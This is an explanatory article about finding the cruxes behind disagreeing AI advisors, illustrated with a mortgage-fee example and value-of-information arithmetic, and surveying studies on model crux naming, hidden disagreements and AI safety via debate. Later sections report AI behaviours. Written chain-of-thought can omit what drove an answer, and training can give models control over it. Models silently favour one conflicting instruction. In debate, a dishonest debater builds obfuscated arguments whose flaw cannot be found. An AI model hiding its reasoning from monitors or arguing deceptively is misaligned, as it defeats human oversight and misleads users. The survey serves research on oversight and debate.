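A crux is a sub-question that the parties answer differently and whose answer could change the conclusion. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same definition for a single model whose rollouts disagree. A crux is often about a fact, but it can also be about a step in the reasoning.

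*Double crux* is a method for finding a crux that both sides share. It comes from CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and Duncan Sabien published a description of it in 2017. Suppose two people disagree about whether schools should require uniforms. They look for a second claim on which they also disagree, such as that uniforms reduce bullying. It is a double crux if the supporter would drop uniforms on learning that they don't reduce bullying, and the opponent would accept them on learning that they do. The method has five steps:

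1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining the terms and choosing a specific case. Where possible, ask what to do instead of what is better.
3. Have each person list their own cruxes separately, then compare the lists. They can also ask each other what would change their minds.
4. Imagine that the shared crux has turned out one way, then the other, and check that each person really would change their mind.
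5. Repeat, with the crux as the new disagreement, until you reach something you can look up or test.

The dispute sometimes ends at step 2. Sabien's *Double Crux* retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to write that something was a "serious possibility", but turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%. AI systems can also use the same term to mean different things. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents applied terms in the same way, then had them reason only with the terms that passed. This cut disagreement by 51% in a content moderation task.

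For Sabien, success means that both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about whether the "if" part is true. They can then check whether it is.

Nobody had formally studied double crux when Sabien described it, and critics doubt that double cruxes are common. Two people's views on the right top rate of tax may each rest on a dozen different considerations, none of which would change either view alone. The critics would instead have each side rank its considerations by how much they affect its confidence, and discuss them in that order. That is probably better for broad questions. Double crux seems to suit practical decisions between people who want the same thing, and many questions people ask AI assistants are of that kind.

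### What the mortgage advisors disagreed about

The home buyer can now go back to the two assistants and ask what each one assumed. The one that said yes had assumed that the buyer would stay for ten years, and the one that said no had assumed three. The fee of $4,000 saves $80 a month, so, ignoring interest:

- over ten years, the buyer saves 120 × $80 = $9,600 and gains $5,600 after the fee
- over three years, the buyer saves 36 × $80 = $2,880 and loses $1,120 after the fee

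Each assistant was right given its own assumptions. The crux is whether the buyer will stay past the break-even point of 50 months. If one assistant had assumed a stay of eight years and the other ten, the difference wouldn't have been a crux, because both figures are well past 50 months.

Many considerations, such as interest, are relevant but aren't cruxes. If the buyer could earn 6% a year on the $4,000, the gain over ten years falls to about $3,200 in today's money, and the loss over three years grows to about $1,370. An advisor who left out interest has made the fee look better than it is. But the advice is still to pay the fee for a long stay and not for a short one, so correcting the omission doesn't settle the dispute.

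In this case the disagreement depends on how long the buyer will stay, which neither assistant could have known. The buyer knows more about their own job, family and neighbourhood, so estimating how long they are likely to stay is more useful than continuing to ask whether to pay.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the buyer decides that there is a 60% chance of the ten-year stay and a 40% chance of the three-year one. On average, paying is then worth:

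0.6 × $5,600 − 0.4 × $1,120 = $2,912

Not paying is worth $0, so the buyer should pay. If the buyer could learn the length of the stay before deciding, they would pay only if the stay would be long, and so avoid the loss on a short one. That is worth 0.6 × $5,600, or $3,360 on average, which is $448 more than paying without knowing. This $448 is the *value of information*, the most money or effort worth putting into settling the crux first.

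The value of information depends on how close the decision is:

| Chance of a ten-year stay | Better choice now | Average gain from that choice | Value of knowing the stay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Don't pay | $0 | $280 |
| 17% (one in six) | Either | $0 | $933 |
| 30% | Pay | $896 | $784 |
| 60% | Pay | $2,912 | $448 |
| 95% | Pay | $5,264 | $56 |

Knowing how long the buyer will stay is most valuable when the chance of a long stay is one in six, because paying and not paying are then equally good on average. At 60%, the buyer is much less sure how long they will stay than at 5%, but the choice is clearer than that uncertainty suggests, because paying gains five times as much if the stay is long as it loses if the stay is short.

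These figures are for an answer that is certain to be correct. Suppose the buyer can only ask a friend at work who predicts transfers correctly 80% of the time. If the friend predicts a short stay, the chance of a long one falls from 60% to 27%. That is a large drop, but 27% is still above one in six, so the buyer should pay regardless of the friend's prediction, and asking is worth nothing. A friend who is right 90% of the time could bring the chance down to 14%, which would change the decision, so asking that friend is worth about $67.

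This gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. Before asking another, the buyer should consider what they would do after each possible answer. If they would do the same thing every time, the question can't help with the decision. If some answer would change the decision, the question is worth asking as long as the improvement it brings on average is worth more than the time and money it takes. Consulting a third assistant takes almost no time or money, but its answer often doesn't improve the decision.

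### Acting while the dispute is open

When nobody can settle the crux in time, a buyer can still use the same arithmetic to decide. If they have no idea which assistant's assumption is better, they could give each a 50% chance, and paying would still be worth $2,240 on average. Refusing would make sense only if they were more than five-sixths sure of the short stay.

The homeowner with the cracked wall is in a similar position. Suppose an engineer's visit costs $500, and missing a moving foundation would add $20,000 to the eventual repair (both figures are invented). Calling the engineer then makes sense if there is more than a 2.5% chance that the foundation is moving. Reassurance from four assistants that share errors and have seen only a photo can hardly bring the chance below that. The homeowner can therefore think the majority is probably right and still call the engineer.

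Averages can mislead when a loss would be hard to bear. If the $4,000 is the buyer's entire emergency fund, keeping it may be reasonable even though paying is better on average. Preferring choices that can be reversed also helps. The homeowner can measure the crack for a month before paying for underpinning, but can't get the money back afterwards.

### Swapping the assumptions

Advisors don't always know or say what they assumed, and Reber and colleagues found that models are poor at predicting their own cruxes. The user can test a suspected crux directly by asking each advisor what it would conclude under the other's assumptions. Rares found that lawyers had failed to ask opposing experts this question.

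The test takes four questions, because each advisor answers under each set of assumptions. For the mortgage, the results should look like this:

| | Told that the stay is ten years | Told that the stay is three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant that said yes** | Pay | Don't pay |
| **Assistant that said no** | Pay | Don't pay |

The assistants agree within each column, so their disagreement came from assuming different lengths of stay. The buyer therefore doesn't need to work out which assistant is more reliable.

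If one assistant instead says "pay" in both columns and the other says "don't pay" in both, the answer depends on which assistant the buyer asks, and the dispute is about reasoning or values. For the three-year stay, the buyer can check for a reasoning error by calculating whether 36 payments of $80 cover the fee. If the assistants agree about ten years but not about three, the buyer needs to examine only the three-year case.

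The user should ask each question more than once, in neutral wording and in a fresh conversation each time. The user should state the assumption as a plain fact and leave out what the other assistant recommended. If the advisors differ on several assumptions, swapping them all at once is the quickest first step. If the answers switch too, the user can then change one assumption at a time to find out which one matters.

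Swapping can't reveal an assumption that both advisors share. The savings stop when the buyer pays off or replaces the loan, even if they stay in the house. A buyer who stays for ten years but refinances after two saves only $1,920, for a net loss of $2,080. If both assistants overlooked this, all four answers could look consistent and the advice could still be wrong.

### What remains when the dispute is about values

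*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about the risks of AI, sorts the premises behind opposing views into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Better evidence can in principle settle factual and causal disagreements. The parties can settle definitional ones by agreeing on how to use a word. Aumann's theorem is about the probability of events, so it gives no reason to expect people to agree on what matters more.

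For a personal decision, though, the advisors don't have to agree on values, because only the user's count. One version of the 2024 protocols by Collina and colleagues works this way. The user has their own *utility function*, a score for how good each outcome of each action would be. Both parties recommend the action they expect to score highest on it, so they can still disagree about the facts but not about what the user should want.

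A user can do something similar by adding values to the swapping test. The two assistants that disagreed about a better-paid job in a distant city can each answer twice, once for someone who cares most about income and once for someone who cares most about living near family. If the assistants agree in each case, they didn't disagree about the facts, and the user has to decide which priority is closer to their own. If the assistants still conflict when given the same facts and values, one of them has probably reasoned badly.

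When users don't know what they value, a concrete trade-off is easier to think about than a principle. If the new job pays $15,000 a year more, the user can ask whether they would give up that much to stay near their parents. No advisor can answer that for them, but they might find out by living in the new city for a few months.

Moral and political questions are harder, because the decision affects other people and no single person's values settle it. Two advisors may disagree about assisted dying because one gives more weight to personal choice and the other to protecting the vulnerable. That difference may well be the crux, but one conversation is unlikely to change either view. The user can often make more progress on the underlying factual questions, such as how often patients report pressure from relatives in places that allow assisted dying. The user can also ask both advisors to explain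 what follows from each set of values rather than choose between them.

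## Whether AI systems can state the assumptions their answers depend on

The home buyer found the crux by asking each assistant what it had assumed. This worked because both assistants reported their assumptions correctly. But an assistant can also list sensible assumptions that have little to do with what determines its answers, and the buyer could not easily tell.

Reber and colleagues tested whether language models can name their own cruxes, the assumptions their answers depend on. The models did this poorly before answering, and a single finished answer revealed only some of the cruxes.

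### Three ways to look for a model's cruxes

In this study, a crux is a point on which a set of rollouts differs. Suppose a model forecasts many times whether the budget airline Frontier will file for bankruptcy. If every rollout assesses Frontier's cash reserves the same way, cash isn't a crux of the model's forecasts, however much it matters to the airline. The importance of a rival's recent bankruptcy is a crux if the rollouts differ on it.

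Reber and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Asking in advance.** Before seeing any forecast, a model names the sub-questions on which the forecasts will differ.
- **Reading one rollout.** A model reads one finished forecast and lists the facts it depends on.
- **Comparing rollouts.** A model reads two finished forecasts of the same event and lists the factual questions on which they differ. It then does the same for every other pair.

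The comparison includes pairs of answers that reach the same conclusion, because they can rest on incompatible assumptions. One forecast that a basketball team will win may be based on the team having few turnovers (losing the ball before a shot). Another may predict the same win based on the team's rebounding, despite many turnovers.

All three methods produce many rewordings of the same crux. The researchers grouped these using a *reranker*, a model that scores how well two passages match. They used it to judge whether settling one crux would settle the other.

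The forecasts covered 59 games in the 2026 US college basketball tournament and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as elections and the Frontier bankruptcy. For each game, each of nine rollouts read one of three prepared reports on each team. The model that named cruxes in advance read all the reports, so it had seen everything the rollouts would use. For each Metaculus event, 29 or 30 rollouts searched the web separately, and the model that named cruxes in advance saw only the question.

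### How well the lists matched

The researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each of two lists, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and calculated the share again.

Suppose, for example, that each list has two cruxes, and the four form two groups of two. The overlap is 100% if each group has one crux from each list, and 0% if each group comes from a single list. Shuffling can assign the list labels to the cruxes in six ways. Four of these give 100% overlap and two give 0%, so the shuffled average is 67%.

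These are the results for the other two methods, each against the cruxes found by comparing rollouts:

| Method | Groups with cruxes from both lists | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, asking in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, reading one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, asking in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, reading one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance matched less often than the shuffled ones in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. The shuffled figure is roughly what two random samples from a single list would score, so a lower score means that the two lists were about systematically different things. It doesn't mean the model did worse than guessing, because a model that guessed by naming irrelevant questions would score close to zero. Cruxes named after reading one rollout came much closer, though in basketball they still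 covered only 29% of the cruxes found by comparing rollouts, against 38% after shuffling.

For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would decide the outcome. The rollouts differed on more specific points, such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

Vague wording explains only part of the mismatch. When the researchers asked for cruxes as specific as the ones from the rollouts, 97% of the new cruxes stated a value, up from 32%. The overlap stayed at about 17%, although the gap to the shuffled figure narrowed from 25 points to 16. Models were at best slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts. An assistant may therefore have little special insight into what its answers will depend on.

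The result is weaker evidence about decisions than about self-knowledge. The study counted every crux equally, even though the number of turnovers in one earlier game may hardly affect a forecast, while free throws could decide the game. The study does not show that the cruxes named in advance were false or unimportant. Most of the models were small, and nobody has checked the reranker's matches against human judgement. On Metaculus, using a second set of cruxes named in advance changed the gap by about ten points but did not reverse it.

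### How many rollouts to compare

Running a basketball forecast twice typically yielded 4 distinct cruxes, or assumptions the answer depends on, and running it nine times yielded 28, with no sign of levelling off. On Metaculus questions, the number of distinct cruxes seemed to settle at about five.

The work grows faster than the number of cruxes, because *n* rollouts make *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Nine rollouts make 36 pairs, and thirty make 435. Stopping early saves much of this work, since five of the nine basketball rollouts gave 61% of the distinct cruxes with only 10 pairs.

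Comparing all 36 pairs cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents per game at discounted bulk prices, which is affordable for a decision about a $4,000 fee. Asking in advance cost about 1 cent, and reading one rollout cost about a tenth of a cent. These figures leave out the cost of producing the forecasts. Grouping the cruxes for the main comparison took 6.4 hours on a graphics processor. An ordinary language model would have taken an estimated 550 hours to judge the same pairs.

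Comparing one assistant's rollouts has a more serious limitation. Like repeating a question, it can't reveal an assumption the assistant makes every time. If the assistant always assumes a ten-year stay, a comparison with a second assistant that assumes three years would expose the assumption. Reber and colleagues compared only rollouts from the same model, so their results don't show how well the method works across different models.

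### Whether models can name a question worth answering

A user may care less about why a model's forecasts vary than about what would be worth finding out. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested this with 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, eight models read the same news articles and named one crux that should be settled within a window of up to 30 days. If the betting put the probability at *p* in the day before the crux was settled and at *p*′ in the day after, the crux scored:

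*p*′ × log₂(*p*′ ÷ *p*) + (1 − *p*′) × log₂((1 − *p*′) ÷ (1 − *p*))

The score is in bits. It is zero if the probability doesn't move and grows with the size of the move.

| What the score is for | Average score in bits | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen time | 0.007 | to 55% |
| The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | to 57% |
| The best time, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% |

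Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than picking a time at random. No model could be expected to reach the hindsight figure, because some of the largest moves came from events nobody could have foreseen.

Small differences in a crux's wording had large effects on its score. One question was whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025. For five models, the crux was whether the police would arrest or identify a suspect, or something similar, and it scored 0.135 bits when two arrests moved the probability of the jewels' return from about 24% to 43%. Another model's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. It scored only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when bettors already expected them.

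This makes the score a harsh measure of whether a model understands what a question depends on. A decisive crux scores almost nothing if everyone has already guessed its answer, and unrelated news on the same day can raise or lower any score. But the cruxes had some practical value, because when Dai and colleagues gave other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average squared error of their forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

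The useful question may be one that only the home buyer can answer. *QuestBench* tested whether models could pick the question that would supply a problem's one missing fact. Models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems, even though they could often solve the complete versions. This shows that solving a problem and spotting what is missing from it are separate skills, although these were older models and current ones may do much better.

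### Conflicts that models don't mention

Sometimes an answer depends on a choice between two things the user wants. The home buyer might ask to keep both the monthly payment and the upfront cost as low as possible. The fee lowers the monthly payment but raises the upfront cost, so an assistant has to favour one or explain the trade-off.

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, studied a similar problem by giving five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority. For example, a model had to be both risk-seeking and risk-averse while advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. The researchers also asked directly whether the roles were compatible. Another model sorted the responses:

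| What the response did | Asked directly | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the roles were incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned only a tension | 63% | 43% |
| Mentioned neither | 4% | 50% |

The models mentioned some conflict in 96% of answers to direct questions about compatibility and in half of their answers to ordinary questions. A direct question also hints that there may be a problem, which probably explains part of the difference.

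When given combined roles, the model followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of its responses. Even among apparent compromises, 35% leaned toward one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. Two assistants could therefore give opposite advice because each put a different wish first without saying so. Asking "Do any of my requirements conflict, and which did you put first?" is a quick way to check, though the answer may still be incomplete.

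### Disagreements hidden behind agreement

Assistants can also seem to agree when they don't. Suppose both tell the home buyer, "Pay the fee if you will stay for a while." If one means at least two years and the other means at least six, they disagree about a four-year stay.

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a manager who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before fixing some software. The manager means an old system called Lua-Torch, but the engineer studies its modern successor, PyTorch. Differences over what a word means made up only about a quarter of the hidden disagreements in the paper's test conversations. The others concerned the standard for judging something, the scope of a task, what people took for granted, or how to carry out a plan.

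In their method, a model reads the conversation and writes multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers separately. If two participants choose different options, they may have a hidden disagreement. Because the options are fixed, no model has to decide whether two differently worded answers conflict.

The researchers planted disagreements in 300 artificial conversations and had a model play the participants. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the hidden disagreements, it found 36% of them. When it wrote multiple-choice questions instead, it found 58%. Only 45% of those questions exposed a planted disagreement, not counting questions that exposed a real one nobody had planted. On a combined score for finding disagreements without wasting questions, GPT-5.4 reached 49.5 out of 100, the best of nine general models. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 51.8, but the difference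 is too small to call it better.

The main obstacle was missing information. GPT-5.4's combined score rose to 82 when it could see each participant's private goals and assumptions. A user can partly solve this problem with AI advisors by asking them as many questions as necessary.

The method also worked outside the artificial conversations. In 18 real meetings with 43 people, the small trained model exposed an average of 2.9 disagreements that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced, compared with 1.9 for GPT-5.4. The method also raised the success rate of teams of AI agents from 25% to 35% on problems where each agent had only part of the information. Telling the agents to reconsider whether they still disagreed raised it only to 26%.

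### Why stated reasoning can omit what mattered

The reasoning that many models write before they answer is only a partial record of how they reached the answer. If a model can do a step of the calculation inside its network, it may never write that step down. An assistant might be biased against upfront fees because its training text contained many warnings about them, then justify its answer entirely with break-even figures.

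The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, treats this as part of a wider problem. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Based on tests of models before their release, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

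In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models' written reasoning to become a poorer guide to how they reach their answers as they improve. It found that models that are better at predicting text can reason better without writing anything down, and that training with rewards, or on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability.

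Comparing rollouts to find cruxes will also miss any influence that none of them mentions, because it compares only their text. Swapping the assumptions is a stronger test because it shows whether the answer changes, whatever reasons the assistant gives. It can still miss an influence that nobody thinks to vary.

### What a system for exposing cruxes would do

These methods could be combined into a system that takes one question, consults rival advisors and reports what their disagreement depends on. Microsoft's Council already does a simple version of this. A fuller system might work as follows:

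| Step | Mortgage example | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the user for missing facts | "Do you have other savings besides the $4,000?" | Partly: *QuestBench* tested the choice of question on puzzles |
| 2. Get several separate answers from each advisor | Five answers from each of two assistants | Yes, with one model at a time |
| 3. Compare the answers in pairs and list possible cruxes | Some answers assume three years and others ten | Within one model, but not across rivals |
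| 4. Merge rewordings | "Will you still have this loan in four years?" and "Will you pay it off within four years?" | Only against another model's judgement |
| 5. Put each possible crux to every advisor as a multiple-choice question | "How long did you assume the loan would last?" | Yes, with people and AI agents, to find hidden disagreements |
| 6. Swap the assumptions and ask again | Both assistants say yes for ten years and no for three | Not in these studies |
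| 7. Rank the cruxes by the value of an answer | The length of the stay comes above a small difference in interest | Not in these studies; *CruxBench* scored single cruxes |
| 8. Show the user the top few and what follows from each answer | "Pay if you expect to keep the loan for more than 50 months" | Not in these studies |

Five answers from each of two assistants make 45 pairs, 25 of which compare one assistant with the other. At the prices in the basketball study, comparing all 45 pairs would cost about 8 to 10 cents. Step 6 is likely to be more expensive, because testing one possible crux on two assistants, with two versions of the assumption and three runs of each, takes 12 more answers. Testing twenty possible cruxes would take 240, so the system would need to discard obviously minor ones first.

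The system shouldn't discard every assumption the advisors share, because the advisors may all be wrong. Cruxes named in advance are a poor guide to where a model's answers will differ, but they could be useful here because they may include something missing from all the answers, such as whether the buyer will refinance. The system could then vary that assumption as well.

The cruxes a user sees may also depend on which model compares the advisors' answers in step 3. From the same basketball forecasts, one model extracted about 160 cruxes per game and another extracted 59. Running the comparison with two models would show how much the choice of model affects the final list.

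The biggest gap in the evidence is at step 8, because Reber and colleagues didn't test whether seeing the cruxes helps people decide. A trial could show one group of users two conflicting answers and a second group the same answers with their cruxes. If cruxes help, the second group should accept more of the correct advice and reject more of the wrong advice.

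## Debate between AI advisors in front of a human judge

A list of cruxes still leaves the user to work out which side of each is right. Another approach is to have the advisors argue and let a person decide between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their zero-sum game, two AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the AI that gave the most true, useful information.

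"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the third statement would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate ends when one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind.

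The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

### How a short debate can settle a long question

Suppose an AI called Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million. The correct figure is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all. Bob, her opponent, asks how many there are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two answers add up to her total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one of the answers is wrong too, and Bob identifies a wrong one. They then split that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can easily check.

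Irving and colleagues show that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can check only short steps could in theory use debate to settle a huge range of problems, including who wins a game of Go from a given position when the number of moves is limited. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits from random pixels, but 88.9% when an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas a debater who uses words can make false claims.

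### Arguments too long for anyone to find the flaw

Bob wins the counting debate because he can tell which half is wrong. But Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* tested debates between people and found the *obfuscated-argument problem*, in which a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

Their simplest illustration also uses primes. It starts with an enormous number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice insists that it is prime, claiming that it has no factor below a certain value and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he can't say which without making progress on finding the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help him.

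Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a plausible sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then builds on it and repeats the process. The judge ends up with a long argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely, and a second who says there must be one somewhere. The judge would see much the same thing if the argument were sound and the second debater were lying. Checking steps at random helps little, because if one step in 200 is wrong, checking ten of them finds it only 5% of the time.

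The advice about the mortgage fee has only a few steps, so this problem hardly arises there. It is more serious for a research report with hundreds of claims.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into sub-claims.
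2. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge.

Alice gains most when Bob's probability is far off and she has correctly said whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. So Bob can doubt the whole argument without identifying the false sub-claim.

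Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their steps a little. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, nine of those 40 could turn out to be worthless and most of the remaining studies would still show that it works. By contrast, a 60-step proof fails if any one step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish unstable arguments that are correct from unstable arguments that are false.

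These are mathematical results, and three members of the team corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with the protocol. The models learned to exploit each other's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges instead of reasoning truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to the training process rather than the size of the models, but they used a model with only one billion parameters, so the failure is weak evidence about what current systems could learn.

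### Early experiments with hidden texts

Most of the experiments from 2022 to 2024 used multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, one- or two-turn debates between people didn't significantly improve the accuracy of judges who could read the story for a short time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported a better result from longer debates in which the debaters could quote the story and the judge couldn't read it. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 team credited the length of the debates, the judges' freedom to ask questions, and their lack of access to the story.

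The 2023 result depended on skilled human debaters and disappeared when GPT-4 took their place. In 2024 experiments with other models, judges became more accurate as the AI debaters got stronger. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly beat asking the weak AI judge for its own answer. So debate worked mainly by showing the judge relevant passages from a text the judge couldn't see. That is still useful to someone whose assistants have each read twenty web pages.

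### Two experiments with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. In *consultancy* sessions, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

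*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror molecules and the 3D printing of organs. Across five experiments, 507 people each chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debate condition had 92 people and the consultancy condition had 80.

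| Set-up | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Same study, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Same study, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Same study, majority of three judges after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Same study, three votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, but with only 92 people, that isn't clearly better than the 50% or so they would have reached by ignoring the debate and flipping a coin. Coin-flippers, however, would have abandoned right and wrong answers equally often. After a debate, 35% of the judges who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. Debate therefore helped people tell good arguments from bad ones, which many interventions in earlier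 experiments on conflicting advice failed to do.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate. In the COVID-19 study, consultancy harmed people with mainstream views most, lowering their accuracy from 63% to 56%. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of their debate sessions.

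Carro and colleagues calculated the voting figures afterwards by forming groups of three from people who had read the same debate, rather than by running a separate experiment. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A user who wants to show a debate to two friends should therefore collect their verdicts separately.

### When the judge is another AI

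A busy user might ask a third assistant to judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tested this with several models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others hardly changed.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The larger models probably had little to gain because they already knew many of the facts, while the human judges knew little about the subjects. This would also explain the results of the experiments with hidden texts.

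In experiments reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second AI, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

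The stronger AI was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so that alone can't explain why only three succeeded. In those three, the critic was also better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its opinion instead of testing it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, one of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a person who stops checking because a second assistant has offered an opinion would be making the same mistake as these judges.

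### Assigned sides and sincere disagreement

In both experiments with human judges, the researchers told each AI which side to argue. The home buyer's assistants chose their own answers, one yes and one no, which changes how much the buyer can learn from their disagreement.

When researchers assign the sides, an AI's arguing for a claim is no evidence that the claim is true. A sincere answer is evidence, and from a reliable assistant it is strong evidence. This matters when comparing debate with consultancy, because the consultant in the COVID-19 study was right only about half the time. People ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which it argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it didn't. If they had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. Consultancy would have matched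 debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time. These studies therefore show that watching a debate is better than listening to one advocate who may have been told to mislead you, but not that it is better than asking one good assistant.

Sincere advisors can also both be wrong, whereas the judges in these experiments always had one correct option to choose. Sincere advisors can concede too, but Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to argue consistently for one side, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have ended up arguing for the same position. Irving and colleagues never wanted to force either AI to lie, so their version allows both to give the same answer. They hope training will teach the AIs that honesty wins.

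Of these experiments, the study by Elasky and colleagues is the closest to what a user can do at home, because its critics were free to agree or disagree.

### Whether models converge on the truth or on the majority

If one assistant concedes after reading the other's answer, it may have noticed a mistake or may just be agreeing with the other. Researchers study this in a set-up without a judge, also called debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

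*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out that a model may revise its answer just because it was asked to reconsider, regardless of what the other models said. Its experiments with five copies of GPT-4o therefore first checked whether each copy kept its answer when asked to think again. When at least one of the other copies was right, switching to a peer's answer did more good than harm. But the gains disappeared in the final vote. The majority was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies received one another's full reasoning or had a leaner exchange, although the full version used 57% more text. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a similar finding by other researchers that discussion is no more accurate than separate answers combined in the same way.

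The mix of models seems to matter. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it, having first instructed some to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one. These are the shares of judges in the minority who changed their answer:

| Panel | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
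| A mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

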